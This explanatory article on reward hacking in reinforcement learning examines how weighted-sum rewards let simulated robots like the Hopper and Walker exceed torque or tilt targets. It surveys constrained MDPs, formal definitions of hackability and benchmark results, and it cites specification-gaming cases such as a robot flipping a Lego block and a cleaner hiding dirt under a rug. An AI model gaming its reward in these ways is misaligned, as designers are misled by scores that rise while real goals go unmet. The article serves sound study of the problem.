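# Reward hacking when a single reward ignores unmet targets

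## What does an agent maximise when it has one reward and several targets?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers use this method to teach simulated and physical robots to walk, for example, and they rarely want only speed. The robot should also stay level and avoid straining its motors, and engineers often have a target for each of these goals that would be good enough. But the agent receives only one reward, which can keep rising while the robot misses one of the targets. Many researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while doing worse at what its designers wanted.

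### Reward and return

At each discrete time step *t*, the agent observes a state (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds), picks an action (how hard to drive each motor) and receives a reward *r*ₜ. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions, often with some randomness. An episode is a run from a starting position to a fall or a time limit.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting a little less:

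G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Chance plays a part in both the policy and the world, so the same policy earns different returns from one episode to the next, and training aims at the average:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The training algorithm compares policies only by this expected return. The practice rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that a single scalar function can define any task. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) object to using the hypothesis as a design rule, without disputing the hypothesis itself. Even if a suitable function exists for every task, it may be too complex for a person to write down.

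### Folding several wishes into one number

The usual way to write it down is a weighted sum. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, give the general shape for walking robots:

reward = λ₀ · (primary reward) − λ₁ · (first penalty) − λ₂ · (second penalty) − …

The primary reward is typically forward speed, the penalties are for things like tilt or torque, and each λ is a weight. Most engineers choose the weights before training and keep them fixed throughout. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite rewards with as many as 16 terms and 11 separately chosen values.

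A weight acts as an exchange rate between quantities that have no common unit. In *MPC-Injection* (2026), the reward for a four-legged robot gives a weight of 4.0 to following the commanded velocity and 0.42 to keeping a good posture. Both terms run from 0 to 1, so perfect posture is worth about a tenth of perfect velocity tracking. The reward also subtracts 2.0 times the square of the forward-backward tilt. Designers seldom calculate such weights. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, cite survey work in which 92% of reinforcement learning experts relied on trial and error to design their rewards.

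### The Hopper and its reward

A small and much-used example is the Hopper, one of the practice environments in Gymnasium, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. The documentation page, Gymnasium's *Hopper*, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, joined by three hinges. An action consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, one torque command per hinge. In version 4 of the environment, Hopper-v4, the reward at each step is

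rₜ = 1 + vₜ − 0.001 · ‖aₜ‖²

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, which means keeping the body above a height of 0.7 and the torso within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. The second term, vₜ, is forward velocity, the distance covered during the step divided by the step's duration of 0.008 seconds. It is negative if the hopper moves backwards. The last term penalises effort, and ‖aₜ‖² is the sum of the squares of the three torque commands.

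These terms differ greatly in size. Each command lies between −1 and 1, so the squared sum is at most 3 and the effort penalty is at most 0.003 per step. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. Before discounting, a hopper that stays upright for a full episode earns 1,000 points for doing so and loses at most 3 for effort. An extra 0.003 metres per second of speed would offset the difference between no effort and full effort.

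By default, the episode ends as soon as the torso leans past 0.2 radians, and the agent loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. So this one reward combines a firm limit on tilt with only a penalty on effort.

MO-Gymnasium, a related library for agents with several rewards, keeps the reward components separate. In its *mo hopper* environment, the agent receives one number for forward progress, one for jumping high and one as a penalty for its actions. Combining them with weights of 1.0, 0.0 and 0.001 gives the standard reward of Hopper-v5. Jump height can still be measured, but with a weight of zero it has no influence on training.

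Walker2d (or Walker) and HalfCheetah are similar to the Hopper and run in MuJoCo, a simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and interact with the ground. Walker is a flat figure with two legs, and HalfCheetah is a flat runner with a horizontal trunk, one front leg and one back leg. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong simulate the Unitree B1, a commercial four-legged robot that weighs 60 kg. They chose it because it falls more readily than the small robots in earlier studies. Its primary reward is forward speed, and its penalties are the size of its roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward-backward tilt).

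### Metrics, targets and constraints

A metric is a measured property of behaviour, such as mean speed, torque or body tilt. A target is the value that a metric must reach or must not exceed. For the B1, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong use pitch as a metric and set its target at no more than 0.2 radians in either direction.

Roy and colleagues state their targets as frequencies. Their agent has to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They first write the reward in the conventional way, as a task reward minus a fixed penalty for each step on which the agent breaks one of these rules. This formula doesn't include the percentages, so changing the 90% target to 50% would leave the reward function the same until somebody altered a weight by hand.

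The alternative is to write the target down as a constraint, an inequality that the policy has to satisfy. Reinforcement learning has a standard framework for this, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions C₁, …, C_K, each with a limit d₁, …, d_K, and asks for the policy that solves

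maximise J_R(π) subject to J_{Cₖ}(π) ≤ dₖ for every k = 1, …, K

J_R is the expected return from before, and J_{Cₖ} is the same kind of expected sum for the *k*-th cost. In the arena, one cost could be 1 on every step the agent spends on forbidden terrain and 0 otherwise. The average of that cost is then the share of time spent there, and the 99% rule becomes a limit of 0.01. A target that sets a minimum, such as a lowest acceptable speed, fits the same form with its sign reversed.

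In a CMDP, a policy that breaks a limit is ruled out however high its return, and a policy within the limit gains nothing by lowering the cost further. A weighted sum would instead trade return against cost. Many CMDP algorithms enforce each limit with a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that grows while the constraint is violated. The limits apply to averages, so a policy can satisfy a CMDP and still exceed a limit in some episodes. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong use a stricter criterion, counting every time step beyond 0.2 radians as a violation, including those during training.

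### When does a missed target count as reward hacking?

The best-known formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions, a proxy that the agent trains on and a true reward that captures what the designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

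In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the three rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), but their true values are 2.5 and 3, so the ranking is backwards and the pair of rewards is hackable. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, the proxy would not reverse the true ranking of any two sets of rooms, and it would be safe. The proxy includes every room the owner cares about and errs only in the weights, which can be enough to make it hackable under the definition.

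But the definition is very broad. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and gives all policies the same value. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. When two linear functions point in different directions, some change in those frequencies always raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. Finding out whether it does requires training agents and observing their behaviour.

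The definition does not quite fit a list of targets, because it needs a true reward function, and designers who have written "at most 0.2 radians of tilt" have not supplied one. But the comparison only requires some way to rank two policies, and a list of targets can do that at least roughly, since a policy that meets them all is better than one that does not. On this reading, which goes a step beyond what Skalse and colleagues prove, the troublesome case is one where the designers have set numerical targets but the reward that the agent maximises does not depend on whether it meets them.

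Some researchers would not call this reward hacking because they keep the term for loopholes, and the standard examples do look different. Google DeepMind (2020) described a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a cleaning task in which dirt under a rug registers as clean. A scripted policy that covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of nothing, while one that cleaned as intended averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 of the four pieces. The reward in both tasks measures the wrong thing, whereas the Hopper's reward measures effort correctly but gives it hardly any weight.

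In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call the second kind of error misweighting, meaning that the proxy and the true reward cover the same wishes but weight them differently. They count it as a possible source of reward hacking, alongside proxies that measure the wrong quantity or measure it in too narrow a domain. Their results suggest that misweighting is the milder fault. They built nine faulty proxies for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, and the true reward fell under one of the four misweighted proxies and four of the five others. But nine proxies is a small sample, and one of the three misweighted proxies that had seemed harmless, an Atari proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly, became harmful when they trained the agent for longer. Calling the error misweighting also implies that correct weights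 exist, which is doubtful for a wish that stops mattering once its target is met.

Another objection is that unwanted behaviour may come from poor training rather than from the reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, reserves "reward hacking proper" for cases in which the written reward makes the unwanted behaviour optimal. It compares two agents that both headed for a pit and looked the same from the outside. The first was under-trained and headed there for a reward of 5, although better options existed. For the second, the reward was 20, which made the pit the best available outcome, and the agent learned to seek it in all ten training runs.

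By that test, some well-known examples of reward hacking are doubtful. El Mabsout and colleagues apply the term to hoppers that stand still and collect about 1,000 points from the upright bonus. Standing still is unwanted, but it does not maximise the reward, because hoppers that move forward earn more than 2,000 points under the same formula.

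## Why can the return rise while a target stays unmet?

A hopper that stands still could earn more reward by moving, so better training could in principle get it moving. Other agents miss a target because they have learned their reward well, and further training makes them miss it by more. In those cases the problem is the reward itself. It may leave out the metric or give it too little weight. It may also include another term with no upper limit, so that a surplus there makes up for the missed target. And most weighted sums give a metric the same weight whether or not it has met its target.

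### An invented walker

The following example is invented, and its numbers have no units. A walker moves at a steady speed v, and its torque cost, which stands for the strain on its motors, is v²/4. Its designers allow a cost of at most 1, so the fastest compliant speed is 2. They train the walker on

reward = v − w · (torque cost) = v − w · v²/4

where w is a fixed weight. This reward is highest at v = 2/w.

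With w = 0.5, the reward is highest at a speed of 4. The torque cost is then 4, four times the limit, and the reward is 4 − 0.5 · 4 = 2. The compliant speed of 2 earns only 1.5. If the walker starts at a speed of 2 and gradually gets faster, its reward climbs to about 1.9 at speed 3 and 2 at speed 4, while its torque cost rises from 1 to 2.25 to 4. An engineer who watched only the return would see steady improvement.

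### The metric is missing from the reward

Setting w to zero removes torque from the reward. The reward then rises with every increase in speed, and only the walker's hardware limits its speed. If the motors can't exceed a torque cost of 9, the reward is highest at a speed of 6, where the motors run constantly at their maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. Their model has the following parts:

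- L attributes describe the state of the world, each scored so that more is better, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- A person's utility is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises strictly with every attribute.
- A robot maximises a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes and rises strictly with each of those.

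Their first theorem is that if the robot maximizes the proxy and the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free resources that the robot could use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the robot had not yet maximized it.

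Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, utility is highest when all four are at 5, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.1 for each of those and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of about 14. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls while the proxy continues to improve. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

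They concede that an attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. A second theorem covers the cases where the loss has no limit, so that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. This requires that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor, and that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can bring this about. It is enough that each attribute adds to utility and uses resources independently of the others, that each extra unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

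The first theorem applies to a walking robot only as far as its assumptions hold. Its proof relies on the shape of C, which makes every attribute compete with every other for the same resources. It doesn't use the person's utility. Speed and low torque do compete in this way, but speed and an upright body may not, since a walker that leans too far falls over and stops. A metric that helps the rewarded ones can therefore stay at a good level without its own reward term. The proof also assumes that the proxy can always rise further, because a robot whose score has levelled off gains nothing from freed resources. Finally, it assumes complete optimisation, which real training seldom achieves.

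Referees raised similar doubts in the reviews that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published alongside *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). One wrote that the result depends heavily on the strict-increase assumptions and called the setting "too restricted to apply directly to any real RL problem". Another rejected the premise of an all-purpose agent, arguing that engineers build systems for specific tasks and test the objective until the results are acceptable. These objections don't invalidate the proofs, but they suggest that the theorem is more useful for predicting which way an omitted metric will drift than how far.

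Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a remedy in which the person keeps replacing the proxy. Each new proxy contains the attributes where an extra unit of resources would currently add the most utility. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates, utility rises at every step. But as a third referee pointed out, picking those attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew it could use it as the reward.

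### The weight is too small

The walker with w = 0.5 has torque in its reward and still uses four times the permitted torque. Doubling the weight to 1 lowers the best speed to 2 and the torque cost to 1, which is exactly the limit. But that weight is only right for one kind of ground. On softer ground, where the torque cost is v²/2, it gives a speed of 1, although the limit would permit √2, or about 1.41. On firmer ground, where the cost is v²/8, it gives a speed of 4 and twice the permitted torque.

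| Torque cost | Best speed with w = 1 | Torque cost at that speed | Fastest compliant speed | Weight that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v²/8 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| v²/4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| v²/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

In every row, the designers would have to know how torque depends on speed to pick the right weight. For a real robot, they usually find that out by training it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about deep learning in general. They write that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off but doesn't set the level of the constrained quantity. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and searching for a coefficient that met this target without overshooting it took seven complete training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least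 70%, and every coefficient they tried either missed the target or exceeded it and reduced accuracy. Coefficients also rarely transfer from one problem to the next, and a designer with several constraints has to choose all the coefficients together.

The walker has a right weight for each kind of ground. Ramirez and colleagues show that such a weight exists whenever the problem is convex, which for the walker means that its reward rises to a single peak and its torque cost curves upwards. Without convexity, there may be no right weight. In their counterexample, the aim is to minimise cos x for an angle x between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below a limit of 0.5. The answer is 30°. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x, which is always lowest at one end of the range. Any c below 1 gives 90°, where the sine is twice the limit, and any c above 1 gives 0°, where the cosine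 is largest.

A reinforcement learning agent could avoid this by randomly choosing each end half the time, which gives an average sine of 0.5 and meets the limit on average. But this is an option only at c = 1, where every mixture of the two ends has the same score, so training doesn't favour the compliant one.

Researchers sometimes build such faults into rewards on purpose to test repair methods. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), one test reward for managing a simulated pandemic is correct except that its penalty for critical cases is 20 times too low. Another test reward, for traffic control, leaves out vehicle speed, so fast traffic on a clear road earns a low return.

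### Another term has no ceiling

Suppose the walker's designers would be satisfied with a speed of 2. With w = 0.5, going from 2 to 4 adds 2 points to the reward, while the torque cost rises by 3, which takes away 1.5 points. The gain from surplus speed outweighs the penalty for missing the torque limit by half a point. If the reward stopped growing at a speed of 2, the weight of 0.5 would be enough to keep the walker within its limit.

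A sum also doesn't show which term produced the points. El Mabsout and colleagues note that a hopper can collect about 1,000 points either by staying motionless or by covering a good distance while being unstable.

They use a small model to show how far this substitution can go. Two objectives have base levels b₀ and b₁ between 0 and 1, and each reduces the score of the other:

f₀ = b₀ · (1 − αb₁) and f₁ = b₁ · (1 − αb₀)

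The number α sets how strongly the two objectives compete. At α = 1, raising both base levels to 0.5 gives two scores of 0.25, a sum of 0.5. Raising one to 1 and leaving the other at 0 gives scores of 1 and 0, a sum of 1. An agent that maximises the sum will therefore abandon one objective. El Mabsout and colleagues conclude that under competition a weighted sum behaves like a logical "or", when the designers meant "and". When competition is weaker, with α below 0.5, the sum is highest when both base levels are at 1. Neither score can exceed 1 in this model, so a ceiling on each term does not always prevent the problem.

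### Nothing changes when the metric crosses its target

The walker's limit of 1 does not appear in its reward, just as the percentages do not appear in the arena task's reward. With w = 0.5, raising the torque cost by 0.1 subtracts 0.05 points, whether the cost started at 0.5, 1 or 3.

Because the slope is uniform, an agent over the torque limit gets no extra incentive to come back under it. An agent already under the limit still earns points for reducing torque further, which is why the walker on soft ground gives up speed it could have used without exceeding the limit.

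A fixed penalty also makes it easy to weaken a requirement without anyone noticing. A designer who lowers w from 1 to 0.5 quadruples the torque cost of the best policy, but the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues regard this loss of accountability as the more fundamental problem with fixed penalties. They limit the criticism to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may suit a preference. If the walker's designers merely preferred low torque, the constant exchange rate would be what they wanted.

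### When learning stops too early

In all the walker examples, the agent finds the policy with the highest reward, but that policy misses a target. A target can also stay unmet when a compliant policy would get the highest reward, because learning stalls before reaching it. The agent already collects reward from the easy terms, as the idle hopper does from the upright bonus. Engineers who have a compliant policy can tell the two failures apart by scoring it and the learned policy under the same reward. If the compliant policy scores higher, learning has stalled, and if it scores lower, the problem is the reward.

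Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out how such a stall can arise in a deliberately tiny problem. An agent faces one of two situations and has two actions, and a different action is correct in each situation. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities that it chooses correctly, and training maximises their sum. The two situations share a parameter that favours the same action in both, so progress on one tends to undo progress on the other. Writing a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂), the speeds of learning are

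change in J₁ = 2a² − ab

change in J₂ = 2b² − ab

When J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, J₂ improves at a rate of about 0.10 while J₁, already behind, gets worse at a rate of about 0.006. The sum therefore rises quickly. Once J₂ is close to 1, it stops interfering and J₁ can recover. But by then the agent rarely chooses correctly in the neglected situation, so it collects very little reward to learn from, and the learning curve stays nearly flat for a long time.

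When Schaul and colleagues started agents at low performance, 20% of the runs hit a plateau, where the rate of improvement was 0.00001 or less. Giving each situation its own network removed the plateaus, and so did training on randomly chosen actions instead of the agent's own. With eight components, each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The comparison with a robot is loose, because the components here are separate situations, while a robot's speed and torque are properties of the same movement. The plateaus in this model are also temporary, although an engineer with a limited training budget might have to stop before one ends.

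Learning can also stall when the agent easily finds a mediocre option. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step towards higher expected reward. In their simplest case, the push towards an option is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best option gives a reward of 1, a mediocre one gives 0.8 and all others give −1. If the policy starts out choosing the best option 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the push towards the mediocre option is more than 17 times as strong. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best option is rare enough at the start, the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long.

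Their proof assumes a simple policy, a single input and exact gradients, but they also tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt contained two instructions, and the model earned half a point for each one it followed. When one instruction was much easier to follow at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. A reward of 1 for following both and 0 otherwise could teach it both. But for some pairs of unequal difficulty, the half-point reward worked quickly, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

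Some agents that look stuck are already maximizing their reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a goal worth M points. Going for the goal commits the agent to a very long wait afterwards, which makes its average reward per step low. If the designers add a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state, the agent earns more by staying there, so better training would not make it go for the goal.

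A stall in training can also hide a faulty reward. Skalse and colleagues mention a HalfCheetah agent that discovered cartwheeling and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. Nobody could have learned from the earlier agents which policy the reward favored most.

### How closely must the reward match what its designers want?

Suppose the walker's true reward has w = 1, but the designers used w = 0.5 by mistake. The true reward is 1 at a speed of 2 and 0 at a speed of 4, but the agent receives 1.5 and 2. The mistaken reward ranks the two speeds in the opposite order, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem, nearly every pair of different rewards is hackable once randomised policies are available.

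They give a simple argument for the case where an agent may choose at random among several policies. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards, another is worst under both, and the agent picks between them at random. Under each reward, any other policy π is worth as much as some mixture of these two. Suppose that mixture has a 40% chance of the best policy under the proxy but a 60% chance under the true reward. Switching from π to a 50% mixture then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This can be ruled out only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

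Restricting attention to policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness, does not help. More interesting unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite. Suppose that the cleaning robot's three rooms have equal true value. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy and lower the true value. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true value is lower. Leaving something out is therefore safe as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included.

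Doubling every value of a non-constant reward gives an unhackable proxy, because the ranking of policies stays the same. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it claims that a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Skalse and colleagues' own abstract also omits this exception.

The theorem also does not show that training will lead to a bad policy, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. The definition of hackability works in both directions, so it also counts excellent policies that the proxy scores poorly, which Skalse and colleagues consider much less worrying. Even when the proxy favours a worse policy, the harm can be small. A weight of 0.99 makes a hackable pair with the correct weight of 1, but the walker that maximises the reward with that weight exceeds its torque limit by only 2%.

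## What do simulated robots do when targets are only penalty terms?

When targets are only penalty terms, simulated robots miss them either because learning stalls or because the reward favours breaking a limit. Published results sometimes include enough numbers to tell which happened.

### The hopper that stands still

A hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps of an episode earns about 1,000 points, at 1 point per step. Each metre per second of average speed adds another 1,000. A hopper that stays up for the whole episode therefore has to travel eight metres in eight seconds to score 2,000.

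El Mabsout and colleagues trained hoppers for 48,000 steps, equivalent to 48 full episodes, in each of ten runs with different random seeds. With the ordinary reward, the average score was 750. Agents often scored about 1,000 by standing still, so the lower average implies that others fell early. When the researchers trained the same algorithm on a logical formula that requires both speed and low effort, the average score on the ordinary reward was 2,289.

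But the ordinary reward can produce a moving hopper after longer training. With that reward, DDPG, the standard algorithm that El Mabsout and colleagues extended, passed 2,000 points after 154,400 steps, and CrossQ, a newer algorithm, did so after 66,600. The comparison ended at 48,000 steps, so the agents with idle hoppers had apparently not finished learning.

The agents probably stall because clumsy movement loses them more reward than it gains. A hopper that lunges forward at 2 metres per second and falls after half a second collects fewer than 200 points. An agent that can balance but can't yet hop would lose most of its score by trying to hop. El Mabsout and colleagues did not test this explanation.

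Their comparison also changed more than how the terms combine. The logical formula covers the speed of each part of the body and the torque at each joint, and has no bonus for staying upright. Under this formula, standing still scores 0.000038 out of 1. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the logic and how much from dropping the bonus.

### The walker that exceeds its limit

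The Walker results in *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) are a clearer case of a faulty reward. They come from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with safety limits. The difficulty depends on a safety coefficient and the limit itself, and lowering either makes the limit harder to satisfy.

The agent 0.1-D4PG subtracts the safety cost from its reward using a tuned fixed weight (the 0.1 in its name). Two others change their weight during training: RC-D4PG, a variant of the same algorithm, and ReLOAD, the method Moskovitz and colleagues propose. The table shows each agent's average results over eight seeds at the strictest of three cost limits, 0.057. "Violation" is the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, with no credit for staying below it.

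| Safety coefficient | Fixed weight: task reward / violation | RC-D4PG: task reward / violation | ReLOAD: task reward / violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (hardest) | 980 / 427 | 313 / 17 | 784 / 157 |
| 0.1 | 979 / 168 | 916 / 0.5 | 949 / 73 |
| 0.2 | 982 / 0 | 981 / 0.3 | 977 / 26 |
| 0.3 (easiest) | 983 / 0 | 982 / 1.3 | 978 / 15 |

The fixed-weight agent's task reward hardly changes from row to row, while its violation ranges from 0 to 427. An engineer who looked only at the task reward could not tell which walkers met their targets.

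In the hardest row, no agent met the limit. ReLOAD earned a reward of 784 but exceeded the limit by 157. RC-D4PG came closest to meeting it but earned less than a third of the fixed-weight agent's reward. Perhaps no policy can make the robot walk well within this limit.

The second row is more informative because RC-D4PG almost met the limit there and still earned 916. If the limit is an average cost per step over 1,000 steps, it allows a total cost of 57, and the fixed-weight agent's total was about 225. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers that agent's reward from 979 to about 956. RC-D4PG's policy would score at most 916 under the same reward, even with no penalty. The fault therefore lies in the reward, which favours the fixed-weight agent's policy over one that nearly meets the limit. A weight of 0.4 would have reversed the ranking of these two policies.

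For a four-legged robot in the same suite, raising the limit left the fixed-weight agent's cost unchanged and its task reward at about 1,000. At a safety coefficient of 0.05, the agent exceeded limits of 0.545, 0.645 and 0.745 by 453, 353 and 253. Adding these to the permitted totals of 545, 645 and 745 gives a cost of 998 each time. The violation shrank only because the limit rose, as one would expect when the reward doesn't contain the limit.

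### A fixed weight that was not a guess

Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a fixed weight with a better justification. On tasks where learners tend to swing between earning reward and obeying the limit, they trained eight agents that adjusted their weights during training. They averaged the final weights and trained new agents with that average held fixed. Four of the tasks involve walking:

| Robot and limited metric | Fixed weight: task reward / violation | ReLOAD: task reward / violation |
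|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 528 / 154 | 592 / 39 |
| Walker, speed | 933 / 502 | 569 / 153 |
| Quadruped, torque | 200 / 359 | 768 / 615 |
| Humanoid, height | 0 / 45 | 650 / 521 |

Results with a fixed weight varied widely. The Walker with a speed limit earned a high reward but greatly exceeded the limit, and the humanoid with a height limit earned no reward and still slightly exceeded its limit. ReLOAD earned more reward with smaller violations only for the Walker with a height limit. On the last two tasks, it earned far more reward but also violated the limits by more. None of these agents met its limit on average, so the comparison doesn't show that a changing weight solves the problem.

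Part of the explanation may be that compliant and non-compliant policies can earn the same reward at the ideal weight, as in the cosine example, so training doesn't favour the compliant ones. The averaged weights may also have been poor estimates of the ideal ones, because they came from unstable learners.

### Limits on speed, height and foot contact

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger comparison, using a benchmark that runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a graphics processor. The benchmark has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels. The costs cover five kinds of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground, and boundaries. The total cost must stay below 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps with ten seeds.

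Three of their learners differ mainly in how they treat cost. PPO, a widely used algorithm, ignores it. PPOCost subtracts it from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. PPOLag learns the weight during training. Three of the tasks limit how a robot may walk:

- In Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged figure incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, which falls from 1.41 to 0.71 metres per second across the levels.
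- In Humanoid Height, it has to keep its centre of mass low, as if walking under a ceiling. The cost grows with the excess height, and the limit falls from 1.3 metres to 1 metre.
- In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk without letting two, three or four of its feet touch the ground.

| Task and level | PPO: reward / cost | PPOCost: reward / cost | PPOLag: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
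| Velocity 1 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,221 / 1.0 | 2,443 / 12.0 |
| Velocity 2 | 5,966 / 1,245 | 1,542 / 0.4 | 1,594 / 13.9 |
| Velocity 3 | 2,583 / 607 | 887 / 1.5 | 844 / 14.5 |
| Height 1 | 5,230 / 20.2 | 3,874 / 15.0 | 2,793 / 6.4 |
| Height 2 | 3,532 / 52.1 | 3,657 / 33.8 | 1,703 / 5.5 |
| Height 3 | 3,868 / 53.8 | 3,754 / 57.5 | 1,984 / 6.2 |
| Lift 1 | 16.8 / 59.5 | 8.6 / 23.0 | 15.5 / 9.6 |
| Lift 2 | 17.0 / 59.1 | 16.3 / 56.7 | 4.9 / 8.8 |
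| Lift 3 | 15.6 / 135.9 | 17.5 / 115.8 | 0.0 / 1.4 |

On the speed task, the fixed weight was stricter than necessary. PPOCost used at most 1.5 of its permitted 25 points of cost, because its reward subtracts a penalty for cost even below the limit. PPOLag used about half of the allowance and earned 10% more reward than PPOCost at level 1 but 5% less at level 3. Differences this small may be due to chance. PPO does not use the speed limit, which is the main difference between levels, yet its reward at level 3 was less than half of its reward at level 2.

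The same weight of 1 was too weak on the height task. At level 3, PPOCost's total cost was more than twice the limit and slightly above that of PPO, which has no penalty. Subtracting that cost from PPOCost's reward leaves about 3,700 points. The best compliant policy from any learner in the study earned 2,753 before the subtraction, so the fixed-weight reward is higher for the policy that breaks the limit. PPOCost had not fully maximised that reward either, since another learner, PPOSauté, reached 5,910 at a cost of 35.7, also above the limit.

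The spider seems to have a different problem. At level 1, PPOLag earned more reward than PPOCost at a lower cost, so its policy would score higher for any positive weight on cost. At level 3, PPOCost's reward minus its cost is about −98. PPOLag's is −1.4, because its policy earned no reward and incurred almost no cost. If the published totals are on the scale used in training, PPOCost failed to find a policy that scores far higher under its own reward. This suggests that learning stalled, as with the idle hopper. But better learning might still not have produced a useful robot, since no agent that met the level 3 limit earned a reward above 0.1.

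PPOCost stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3. PPOLag did so on seven, eight and eight. Staying within the limit often lowered PPOLag's reward, and Tomilin and colleagues note that it fails to reach high rewards.

### Where a fixed weight was enough

The fixed weight did better in some of these results. In the two easier Walker settings of Moskovitz and colleagues, it had no violations and a slightly higher task reward than ReLOAD, which exceeded the limit in both. In Walker Pathway, another CRAX task, a two-legged robot has to place its feet between hazards. At the hardest level, PPOCost earned a reward of 4,303 with a cost of 8.9. That was the highest reward of any learner that stayed within the cost limit, and about twice PPOLag's 2,076.

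When a limit is easy to meet, an agent's staying within it is weak evidence that the penalty weight works. At level 1 of Humanoid Height, PPO stayed within the limit without any penalty. The walker agents with zero violations might also have done so without a penalty, but that comparison did not include an agent trained without one.

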